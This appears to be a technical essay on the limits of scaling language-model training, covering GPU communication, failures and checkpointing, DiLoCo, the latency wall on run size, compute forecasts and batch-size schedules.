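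Faster chips make communication harder to hide behind computation. The H100's peak arithmetic speed is more than three times the A100's, but the links between GPUs in a server are only 1.5 times as fast, and those between servers twice as fast. On the same training job, with the best layout for each chip, Fernandez and colleagues measured a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s. Each H100 still did about 2.2 times as much useful work as an A100, but this gain was much smaller than the increase in peak speed.

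MFU also fell in these tests as models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models require more arithmetic, but they also have more parameters and gradients to exchange. Longer sequences raised MFU because they give each GPU more arithmetic for the same exchange of parameters. However, lengthening sequences without reducing their number enlarges the batch, which has the usual effect on how much text the run needs.

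### Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a run eight times the size of the largest in these experiments. The 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, starting with batches of 4 million tokens in sequences of 4,096. Meta doubled both the batch size and the sequence length after 252 million tokens, then doubled the batch size again, to 16 million, after 2.87 trillion. It used smaller batches early for stability and larger ones later for efficiency. The run took about 1.15 million steps, almost a third of them in the first 18% of the tokens.

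Meta split each copy of the model across 128 GPUs, using 8-way tensor and 16-way pipeline parallelism. The groups that exchanged parameters and gradients therefore had at most 128 members, and Fernandez and colleagues saw little exposed communication at that size. The last column divides the total computation of the full run by the measured speed. This assumes that each cluster did the entire run at the final batch size without stopping.

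| GPUs | Copies of the model | Sequences per copy per step | TFLOP/s per GPU | MFU | Days for the full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 32 | 430 | 43% | 125 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 16 | 400 | 41% | 67 |

Doubling the cluster made training 1.86 times as fast, 93% of the ideal speedup. The pipeline may explain most of the loss. Each pipeline stage held about eight layers. If Meta interleaved them one layer at a time, the bubble would have grown from 6% of the computing time to 12% when the number of sequences per model copy halved, which alone would slow each GPU by about 5%. In the last phase of pretraining, when the model learned to read 131,072 tokens at once, Meta also split each sequence over 16 GPUs, and MFU was 38%.

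Meta could instead have doubled the batch to 32 million tokens when it doubled the cluster, which would probably have kept each GPU at 430 TFLOP/s. Under the law of Bergsma and colleagues, B_crit is about 118 million tokens for a run of 15.6 trillion, which implies that the larger batch would have needed 12% more text to reach the same loss. Keeping the batch at 16 million reduced each GPU's speed by 7%. The two inefficiencies were evidently of similar size, but the law is too uncertain so far beyond its data to show whether Meta chose correctly.

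### Failures

MFU usually covers only completed steps, so it leaves out time lost to interruptions, which are frequent on a cluster of this size. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of the Llama run, of which 47 were planned for maintenance or changes to the run. It attributed about 78% of the 419 unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and GPU problems were the largest group. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times. With 90% useful time, the 67 days in the table become 74.

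After a failure, the run restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the optimizer's state. Frequent checkpoints take time to save, while rare ones mean that more work has to be repeated. Let F be the average time between failures, c the time to save a checkpoint, r the time to restart, and τ the time between checkpoints. A failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the share of time lost is about

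lost share ≈ c/τ + τ/(2F) + r/F

It is smallest when τ = √(2cF), which gives

lost share ≈ √(2c/F) + r/F

The Llama run failed about every 3.1 hours. If each checkpoint paused training for 10 seconds and each restart took 10 minutes (both figures are invented), the best interval between checkpoints would be about 8 minutes. The run would then lose 9.6% of its time, in line with what Meta achieved. Failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of GPUs, so a cluster of 100,000 equally reliable GPUs would stop every half hour and lose about 43% of its time on the same assumptions. Cutting the restart to one minute would reduce that loss to 14%. Very large clusters therefore depend on quick restarts, spare machines and ways to keep training without the failed part.

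A machine that slows down can be harder to find than one that fails, because thousands of healthy GPUs also appear slow while they wait for it. Meta built tools to identify GPUs whose communication looked suspicious. It also saw throughput vary by 1 to 2% over the day, which it attributed to higher temperatures around noon.

### Benchmark times at several cluster sizes

MLPerf times include both the time GPUs spend waiting and the time they spend processing extra text. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each published time is an average over several runs, excluding the fastest and the slowest. For language models, this average is still uncertain by very roughly 5%. The runs last minutes, so they provide little evidence about failures.

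NVIDIA entered its new Vera Rubin system in MLPerf Training v6.1 in November 2026. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark took 16 minutes on 256 GPUs and about four on 1,024. A technical post from NVIDIA (2026) gives the second time as 4.14 minutes, so quadrupling the GPUs achieved 97% of the ideal fourfold speedup. The table also includes the times CoreWeave reported to MLCommons in the previous round, in June, for the same model on NVIDIA's older GB300 system.

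| System | GPUs | Minutes | Speedup | Share of ideal | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 256 | 16 | 1 | | 68 |
| Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 3.9 | 97% | 71 |
| GB300 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 1 | | 189 |
| GB300 | 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.8 | 90% | 211 |
| GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 2.7 | 69% | 276 |

CoreWeave's first doubling achieved 90% of the ideal speedup, and its second achieved 76%. The first saved 2.5 minutes and used 22 additional GPU-hours, while the second saved about a minute and used 65. The table doesn't establish that Vera Rubin scales better than GB300, because the larger Vera Rubin cluster is half the size of the smallest GB300 cluster. NVIDIA also trained DeepSeek-V3 on 10,240 GB300s, in the fastest time of the November round for that model. That entry and one from Microsoft were the largest of the round.

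DeepSeek-V3 is a demanding test of a network because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which leaves relatively little computation to overlap with communication. NVIDIA notes that as developers have adopted such models, communication has increasingly determined how well training scales. The company has responded by connecting more GPUs with faster links. Its recent racks connect 72 GPUs with the kind of link that used to join 8, and each Vera Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB per second of this bandwidth, four times as much as an H100. Fernandez and colleagues had expected larger groups to help because they leave more room for tensor parallelism. On 1,024 GPUs, Vera Rubin took 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 for GB300. A faster GPU shortens each step without needing a larger batch, which an additional GPU often cannot do.

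Scaling figures like these depend heavily on how well the smaller cluster ran. In the June round, the computer maker HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300s. Its first setup took 475 minutes. Shortening the learning-rate warmup to 150 steps cut the time to 158 minutes, and also reducing the batch size cut it to 50. If HPE had kept the large batch, the run would have taken about three times as long as necessary, and any big cluster compared with it would have seemed to scale better than it really did. Scaling also depends on the network. Cisco, which built its clusters around its own Ethernet switches, reported keeping 76 to 80% of the ideal speedup when it doubled the number of GPUs for language-model pretraining.

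### Synchronising less often

All these runs synchronise their GPUs at every step. The main alternative is to let parts of the cluster train separately for a while and then merge the results. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) developed a version of this for language models in *DiLoCo*, short for distributed low-communication training. It has two loops:

1. Several workers, each of which may be a whole cluster, start from the same parameters θ. Each one trains on its own part of the text for H inner steps with AdamW and ends at its own parameters θᵢ. The workers exchange nothing during this time.
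2. The workers then average their total movements, Δ = average of (θ − θᵢ). An outer step treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared parameters with Nesterov momentum:

m ← μm + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μm)

Every worker then starts again from the new θ. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the outer step would average the workers' parameters. Douillard and colleagues used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, so the shared parameters keep moving in directions that the workers' updates have had in common over several rounds. With H = 500, eight workers exchanged data 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism.

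Synchronising less often saves the most time when the link between workers is slow. Training the 70-billion-parameter model across two sites, for example, would mean sending 140 GB at each synchronisation, at two bytes per parameter. That takes 11 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, while each site needs 4.1 seconds to compute a step. Synchronising at every step would therefore leave the GPUs idle for almost three quarters of the time, unless the exchange overlapped with computation. Synchronising every 100 steps would add about 0.11 seconds per step, or less than 3%.

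Training over such distances works, at least at a modest scale. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), from Prime Intellect, describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens using DiLoCo, with up to 14 servers on three continents. The servers spent 83 to 96% of the time computing, and MFU was 36 to 41%, about what Meta got inside one data centre. However, each server had fast links among its own GPUs, and 14 servers are a very small cluster by current standards.

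Infrequent merging also reduces the effect of slow machines. Brief delays partly average out over hundreds of steps, and if one worker fails, the others can carry on. But DiLoCo changes nothing within a worker, so a site with 8,192 GPUs still has to run its all-gathers, fill its pipeline and restart after its own failures. The outer step still moves a full set of parameters, which causes a burst of traffic unless the developer spreads the exchange over several steps or compresses it.

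The effect of merging less often depends on the model's size and the number of workers. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to DiLoCo runs with models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With several workers, small models ended at a higher loss than under ordinary data parallelism, and adding workers widened the gap. The gap shrank as the models grew, and with two workers DiLoCo reached a slightly lower loss for models of several billion parameters. Even a single worker did better with the outer step than without it, so part of the benefit comes from the outer momentum rather than from reduced communication.

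They also found that the optimal batch size, measured as the total text that all workers process in one inner step, was larger with DiLoCo. That lets a developer use more GPUs at once. Batch size is still limited, because the workers train in parallel from the same starting point and much of what they learn between merges overlaps.

In the original paper, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model in four ways and compared its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss.

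| Method | Text processed | Steps in sequence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The last three runs used the same amount of text and computation. DiLoCo got better results than the run with one large batch, closing about half of the gap between that run and the one that took all its steps in sequence. The other half remained even though DiLoCo's eight workers hardly communicated.

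## The largest run that fits in a fixed time

Every training method described so far, including DiLoCo, takes at least some of its steps one after another. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated how this limits the size of a run that has to finish in three months, however many GPUs the developer buys. They estimated that, on 2024 hardware, GPUs would start to lose much of their efficiency beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that no number of GPUs could finish a run larger than about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in time. For comparison, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

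### Less work for each GPU in each step

At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows as N², so the number of GPUs needed to finish in a fixed time also grows as N². Each step takes 6NB operations, so each GPU's share is proportional to B/N. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the batch size B grows as N^(1/3). Under that assumption, a model 1,000 times as large has a batch 10 times as large, and each GPU does a hundredth as much arithmetic per step.

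They based this exponent on the gradient noise scale. The closer a model is to the best possible predictions, the more text it takes to detect its remaining errors. They therefore took the critical batch size to be inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss above the minimum any model could reach. In the Chinchilla results, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^(−1/6), so the critical batch size grows as C^(1/6), or N^(1/3). They started from a batch of 4.2 million tokens for a dense model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about GPT-3's compute.

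Their simulator reduces a Transformer to its large matrix multiplications, two per layer, and adds up three kinds of delay:

- **Memory traffic.** An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but its main memory delivers only 3.35 TB per second. When it multiplies two square matrices, they need about 900 rows and columns to keep the arithmetic units busy. Splitting the work among more GPUs makes the matrices smaller.
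- **Network traffic.** The simulator counts the data that each form of parallelism sends, and distinguishes fast links within a server from slower ones between servers.
- **Latency.** Each multiplication and each message takes some minimum time, however little data it involves.

For each size of run, the simulator searches for the smallest cluster that can finish in three months and the best way to divide the work. It leaves out hardware failures and assumes that GPUs never have to recompute intermediate results, so its limits are probably too high for a real cluster with the same batch sizes.

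Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the end of efficient scaling as the point where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Dense models reach this point at training runs of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on V100s, 3 × 10²⁸ on A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ on H100s. The limit is lower on the H100 than on the A100 because arithmetic speed increased more than memory and network bandwidth between the two.

A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would train a model with about 13 trillion parameters on 260 trillion tokens, with a batch of about 27 million tokens. If each H100 delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the run would need 6.4 million of them, or one GPU for every four tokens in the batch. Each step would last about 0.8 seconds.

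Past this point, adding GPUs still helps, but less and less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilization typically falls as the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs when bandwidth is the bottleneck. If it falls as the cube root, eight times as many GPUs would make the run four times as fast. When latency is the bottleneck, extra GPUs add no speed.

### The latency wall

Each layer in the simplified Transformer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass before the next layer can start. (The backward pass also computes gradients for the parameters, but other layers do not have to wait for those.) A step therefore takes at least 4 × layers × latency. If the run has to finish in time t, it has D/B = 20N/B steps, so the time available for each one is tB/(20N). The run is possible only if

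4 × layers × latency ≤ tB / (20N)

N ≤ tB / (80 × layers × latency)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and doubled it to allow for the network. With 9 microseconds and 120 layers, a step takes at least 4.32 milliseconds. Three months, or 7.8 million seconds, is long enough for 1.8 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the run can process 7.2 quadrillion tokens, enough to train a model with 360 trillion parameters. Epoch AI uses the same inputs and rounds this to 400 trillion. The compute is 6ND, or about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which rises to 2 × 10³¹ with the rounded figure.

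The largest N is proportional to the batch size B and inversely proportional to the number of layers. Compute grows as N², so doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers quadruples the compute of the largest possible run.

| Change from the baseline | Largest model (parameters) | Compute at the wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 trillion | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| Batch of 8 million tokens | 720 trillion | 6.2 × 10³¹ |
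| 60 layers | 720 trillion | 6.2 × 10³¹ |
| Six months | 720 trillion | 6.2 × 10³¹ |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds | 3,600 trillion | 1.6 × 10³³ |
| 10 tokens per parameter | 720 trillion | 3.1 × 10³¹ |
| 200 tokens per parameter | 36 trillion | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |

A developer who wants to keep the GPUs busy reaches the latency limit at a smaller scale. If each pipeline stage holds one layer, a schedule without idle time needs about twice as many microbatches as there are layers. Every stage performs six multiplications per microbatch, including those for the parameter gradients, so the step takes at least 12 × layers × latency, three times the minimum when idle time is allowed. The largest model is therefore a third of the size and takes a ninth of the compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put this limit at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, using 100 layers instead of 120.

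Latency hardly matters in current runs. They calculate that a typical multiplication in Falcon-180B's training took about a millisecond on one GPU, more than 100 times their minimum. Even at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, latency across a few hundred layers would take up only 10 to 20 milliseconds of the 0.8-second step, so bandwidth causes that earlier loss of efficiency.

### How the batch law moves both limits

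The wall calculation keeps the batch size and the number of layers fixed, although both grow with the model. From a fit to the models in the Chinchilla study, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the number of layers grew as about N^0.27, which nearly cancels the effect of the batch size growing as N^(1/3). According to Epoch AI, including both raises the wall only to about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A batch that grows faster than the depth has a much larger effect because it compounds. A larger batch makes a larger run possible, which can then use a still larger batch. Suppose B/layers grows as C^α. If a fixed ratio would allow a run R times the size of some reference run, the growing ratio allows a run R^(1/(1 − 2α)) times the reference size. When R is 10 million, an α of 0.1 raises the limit by nearly two orders of magnitude, and an α of 0.2 raises it by nearly five.

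The simulator's results are similarly sensitive. Epoch AI repeated the calculation with Zhang and colleagues' law, in which the 20% threshold grows as D^0.47. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had also tried DeepSeek's formula. The third column gives each formula's batch size at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

| Batch law | Growth with compute | Batch at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (tokens) | Efficient scaling ends (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
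| N^(1/3) | C^0.17 | 27 million | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| D^0.47 | C^0.24 | 105 million | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| DeepSeek's | C^0.33 | 530 million | 3 × 10³³ |

The first row was a guess from theory, while the second is based on experiments. Given the evidence since 2024, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP looks too low for the point where efficient scaling ends. But a dense run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would process about 3 quadrillion tokens, roughly 130,000 times as many as the longest run used to fit the D^0.47 law. A small error in the exponent would change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

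The same law also changes the limit on run size. If batch size grows as D^0.47 and depth as N^0.27, the inequality gives a limit of about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cost would limit training long before that. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that even 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### The forecast after two years

In November 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years, or late 2027. It started from a largest known run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of four to five times a year. Those figures imply about four years, since the largest run would have to grow 400-fold. Three years is about right for the 10²⁸ FLOP in the paper's abstract.

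Growth has since stayed close to the assumed rate. xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's records as of mid-2026 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 20 times the record of two years earlier and a twentieth of 2 × 10²⁸. These totals may include reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which case the pretraining runs were smaller.

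Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would happen in mid-2028 and one of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in late 2032. To meet the original date, the largest run would have to grow another twentyfold in about a year.

No known data center can yet perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per H100, it would perform 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would need five months for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of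 2027. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double these totals, and so could combining sites.

Companies also rarely devote all their hardware to one run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large developers use a lot of compute for experiments to find out which training recipes work. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. The largest run can grow faster than that only if it lasts longer or uses a larger share of the chips.

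In an earlier study of the limits to training by 2030, Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit training first, followed by chip supply. It put the latency wall at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP and considered runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by then. A run of that size would be ten times larger than the point at which H100s lose efficiency under the N^(1/3) law, but well within the efficient range under the D^0.47 law. No known run has come close enough to either limit to test the simulator.

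The published results stop at the H100, so newer networks complicate the comparison, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated some improvements to the H100. In the table, "fast links" means that any two GPUs in the cluster can communicate at the speed of the links within a server.

| H100 cluster | Efficient scaling ends, dense (FLOP) | Efficient scaling ends, sparse (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As built in 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
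| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Fast links everywhere | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and a tenth of the latency | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

NVIDIA's racks of 72 GPUs fall between the first and third rows, since a run of this size would still need millions of GPUs in tens of thousands of racks. The newer chips also do more arithmetic per second, which offsets part of the gain in bandwidth. The limit for dense models has probably risen above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but these results do not show by how much.

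### Ways round the wall

Larger batches would help most, because they ease both the bandwidth and latency limits. They require more tokens once the batch is a sizeable fraction of B_crit, but the batch assumed in the wall calculation is far below that point if the data laws hold. For 7.2 quadrillion tokens, Bergsma and colleagues' law gives a B_crit of about 2 billion tokens, 500 times the assumed batch. This is another enormous extrapolation, but it suggests that assuming a batch of 4 million tokens is far too pessimistic for a run of that length.

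Halving the number of layers while keeping the same number of parameters makes each layer's matrices twice as large, which also gives the GPUs more work to divide. The resulting loss in model performance is harder to estimate from Hoffmann and colleagues' results, because they never tested whether the depths they chose were the best ones. Some developers may be moving toward more depth instead. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model as "lightly looped", which usually means that each token passes through some layers more than once. Looping adds sequential operations without adding parameters, so it counts as extra depth for the latency wall.

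Lower latency would not reduce accuracy, but it depends on hardware that has improved slowly. Epoch AI found that latency had improved less since 2017 than any other relevant measure of GPU performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think anything like present technology could cut latency at most about tenfold, from 9 microseconds to 0.9, because 0.9 microseconds is only a few times as long as one read from a GPU's main memory. The starting figure of 9 microseconds is optimistic for very large clusters, because it assumes that the delay does not grow with the number of GPUs, whereas with rings and trees it does.

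The wall directly limits only the number of steps, and so the number of tokens. A developer can therefore use more compute within the same 7.2 quadrillion tokens by making the model wider and training on fewer tokens per parameter. Epoch AI does not expect developers to escape the wall this way, because the loss would be higher than the same compute could otherwise achieve. A moderate change may still be practical, since Kaplan and colleagues found that a somewhat larger model saves many steps for little extra compute. Developers who train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, usually to make them cheaper to run, reach the wall with less compute. At 200 tokens per parameter, the wall is at a tenth of the baseline compute.

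### Sparse models

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that a mixture-of-experts model still needs 20 tokens for each of its total parameters, not just for each active one. With the same batch and depth, the wall then still allows 360 trillion parameters. If only an eighth of them are active for each token, the run takes an eighth of the compute, about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the best amount of text depended on the active parameters instead, the wall would stay at 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. They list which parameter count determines the best amount of text as an open question.

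Sparsity also splits the batch, since each expert receives only some of the tokens. With 64 experts and one expert per token, a batch of 4 million tokens gives each expert about 62,000, before any division among GPUs. The matrix multiplications become smaller, which makes memory traffic harder to overlap with computation.

A larger batch could make up for both effects. The simulator assumes that the batch grows as the square root of the ratio of total to active parameters, which exactly offsets the fall in the latency wall. With this assumption, sparse models scale efficiently up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on A100s and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s. Both limits are higher than those for dense models, but on V100s the limit for sparse models is slightly lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had no measurements to support the square root. Sparse models would reach the latency wall at less compute than dense ones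 if the useful batch grows more slowly than this, and at more compute if it grows faster.

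## Larger useful batches from schedules and optimizers

The largest run that fits in three months depends heavily on how fast the useful batch grows. The laws fitted since 2024 mostly describe AdamW with a constant batch size. More recent studies enlarge the batch during training, replace AdamW, or do both.

### Measuring the limit partway through a run

A law for fixed batches gives one number for a whole run, although McCandlish and colleagues had seen the useful batch grow tenfold or more during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, William Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured the limit at individual points in training. They used saved checkpoints of the institute's OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and followed the same procedure at each checkpoint:

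1. They started several short runs, or branches, from the checkpoint. Each branch multiplied the batch size by some factor k and the learning rate by √k.
2. They trained every branch on 2 billion tokens, to give the loss time to recover from the sudden change.
3. They took the limit to be the largest batch whose smoothed loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

The limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar, which supports the earlier finding that model size matters little. The gradient noise scale underestimated the limit by orders of magnitude for both models. For the larger model it also did not follow the same trend as the limit, so multiplying it by a constant would not correct it.

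A limit that levels off is hard to reconcile with laws in which the best fixed batch keeps growing with the amount of text. Merrill and colleagues tried to derive such a law from their own curve. If the best fixed batch is the one with the smallest average squared distance from the changing limit, it equals the average of that limit over the run. A limit that grew as the square root of the tokens processed would make the best fixed batch two thirds of the final limit, so it would also grow as a square root. If the limit grew logarithmically, so would the best fixed batch. Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether their measured curve implies the square-root law. The two results do not yet conflict, because the 20% threshold in Zhang and colleagues' law passes 17 million tokens only for runs of more than about 5 trillion tokens, and the last 7-billion-parameter checkpoint had seen about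 2 trillion.

The tolerance of 0.01, which Merrill and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily, is a bigger problem. On the loss curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the loss of a model trained on 300 billion tokens falls by only about 0.0005 over the next 2 billion. Late in training, a branch could therefore learn almost nothing and still pass the test. The test then mainly detects whether the larger batch and higher learning rate disturb the model, and is a poor measure of how efficiently the model uses its text. The test is stricter early in training, when the loss falls quickly, so the rapid early rise is better established than the plateau at 17 million tokens.

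### A test run with a growing batch

Merrill and colleagues then used their measurements to train a 1-billion-parameter model. The batch started at 4.2 million tokens and doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, when the measured limit had reached the new size. They multiplied the learning rate by √2 at each doubling. Two other runs kept the batch fixed, one at the smallest of these sizes and one at the largest. All three runs trained on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero.

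| Batch (tokens) | Steps | Steps saved | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million | 157,000 | | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 4.2, then 8.4, then 16.8 million | 89,000 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 16.8 million | 39,000 | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The growing batch gave the lowest loss and saved 43% of the steps, but the final losses differ by at most 0.0073, less than the tolerance that defines the limit. By that standard the three runs tie, and the fixed large batch is the best choice because it took a quarter of the steps. It exceeded the measured limit for the first 503 billion tokens, about three quarters of the run, yet its final loss was only 0.002 worse than the small batch's. Either exceeding the limit early does little lasting harm, or the measured limit was too low.

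Such small gaps may also be partly chance, since the comparison has only one run of each kind. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026), the losses of a 100-million-parameter model had standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.009 across runs that differed only in random seed. Longer runs of larger models probably vary less, but nobody measured that variation here.

The gaps, if real, matter, because on Hoffmann and colleagues' curve a loss difference of 0.002 at this amount of text is equivalent to roughly 4% more tokens, and a difference of 0.01 to nearly 20%. Bergsma and colleagues' law predicts a much larger penalty, with the fixed batch of 16.8 million needing about 40% more text than the batch of 4.2 million to reach the same loss. The small-batch run may have been at a disadvantage, because Merrill and colleagues set its learning rate by the square-root rule and did not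 tune it separately.

The smaller batches did slightly better on other measures. On the correct answers to a set of question-answering and other tasks, the small batch scored 1.000 bits per byte, the growing batch 1.008 and the fixed large batch 1.019, where lower is better. The fixed large batch also did worst on both collections of held-out text. A developer who needs to finish training quickly might well accept these slightly worse results for a run with 75% fewer steps.

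As with GPT-3's ramp, increasing the batch size during training shortens the run less than the final batch size suggests. The first 168 billion tokens were 26% of the training text but took 45% of the steps.

### Why a small batch can stall

Zhou and colleagues also recommend raising the batch during training, for a different reason. The original trade-off curve assumes that the developer picks the best learning rate for every batch size. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the learning rate ε constant, as it is for most of a warmup-stable-decay schedule. If the loss curves equally in every direction, the number of real steps that match one noiseless step becomes about

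1 / (1 − m/B), with m = ½ × ε × noise scale

When the batch size B is no larger than m, the noise undoes all the progress and the loss stops falling. Larger batches need fewer steps, but eventually each extra token helps little. Matching one noiseless step takes B²/(B − m) tokens, which is lowest when B = 2m. If m were 0.5 million tokens, this would take 3.6 million tokens with a batch of 0.6 million, 2 million with a batch of 1 million, and 2.7 million with a batch of 2 million. The noise scale rises during training, so the smallest workable batch and the most token-efficient batch rise too.

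Because the noise scale changes, no simple formula covers a whole run. Zhou and colleagues joined three curves to approximate how the number of tokens depends on the number of steps: one for very large batches, one for very small batches and a parabola between them. They fitted these to five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. The fit is good, but it uses ten parameters. All the runs also used the same learning rate, and m is proportional to the learning rate, so lowering it for small batches would move the point at which training with those batches stalls.

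Zhou and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on 500 billion tokens, using either a fixed batch of 4 million tokens or one that grew from 2 to 4, 5 and then 6 million, increasing every 125 billion tokens. The growing batch gave a lower training loss and better scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but it did not save time. It was half the size of the fixed batch for the first quarter of the run and averaged only 3.6 million tokens, so training took about 140,000 steps instead of 125,000. Some of the improvement may come from those extra steps.

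The result also depended on other settings. When Zhou and colleagues cut weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01, the advantage nearly disappeared by the end of training. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as Merrill and colleagues did, brought no benefit. Enlarging the batch by lengthening the sequences temporarily reduced performance. The advantage persisted through another 100 billion tokens of training with a falling learning rate.

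### Fitting the batch to the learning rate

Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, derive a schedule from the learning rate alone. They start from an upper bound on the final loss in convex optimization, where the loss surface is a single bowl. Language models do not satisfy that assumption, but the formula matched their loss curves well after the first part of training. Only one term of it depends on the batch sizes:

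noise penalty ∝ sum over all steps t of η_t² / (B_t × R_t)

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, B_t is the batch size and R_t is the sum of the learning rates in all later steps. Noise early in training does little damage because many later steps can correct it. Noise near the end is costly because R_t is small, unless the learning rate has fallen too. For a fixed number of steps and tokens, the penalty is lowest when

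B_t ∝ η_t / √R_t

The best batch-size schedule therefore depends on the shape of the learning-rate schedule, but not on the peak learning rate or model size. The table gives batch size as a multiple of its average over the run. The last column comes from tests on a Llama-style model with about 1 billion parameters.

| Learning rate | Best batch size | Noise penalty, fixed batch | Noise penalty, best schedule | Fall in perplexity |
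|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fall to zero | 1 throughout | 1 | 1 | |
| Cosine fall to zero | Rises from 1 to 1.2, then falls to zero | 1.06 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Constant, with a linear fall over the last 10% of steps | Rises from 0.53 to 2.3, then stays there | 2.47 | 1.9 | 2.5% |
| Constant | Rises from 0.5, steeply at the end | 5.3 over 40,000 steps, more in longer runs | 2 | 14.6% |

Under the same formula, changing the batch size during training does not help if the learning rate falls linearly to zero. This linear decay also does at least as well as any of the other learning-rate schedules paired with its best batch schedule, if both use their best peak rate. Growing the batch therefore recovers what is lost by keeping the learning rate high for too long. Many developers accept that loss because a constant learning rate lets them decide later when to stop. Merrill and colleagues' test fits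 this account because their schedule was meant for a much longer run, so the learning rate had barely begun to fall when the final 50 billion tokens started.

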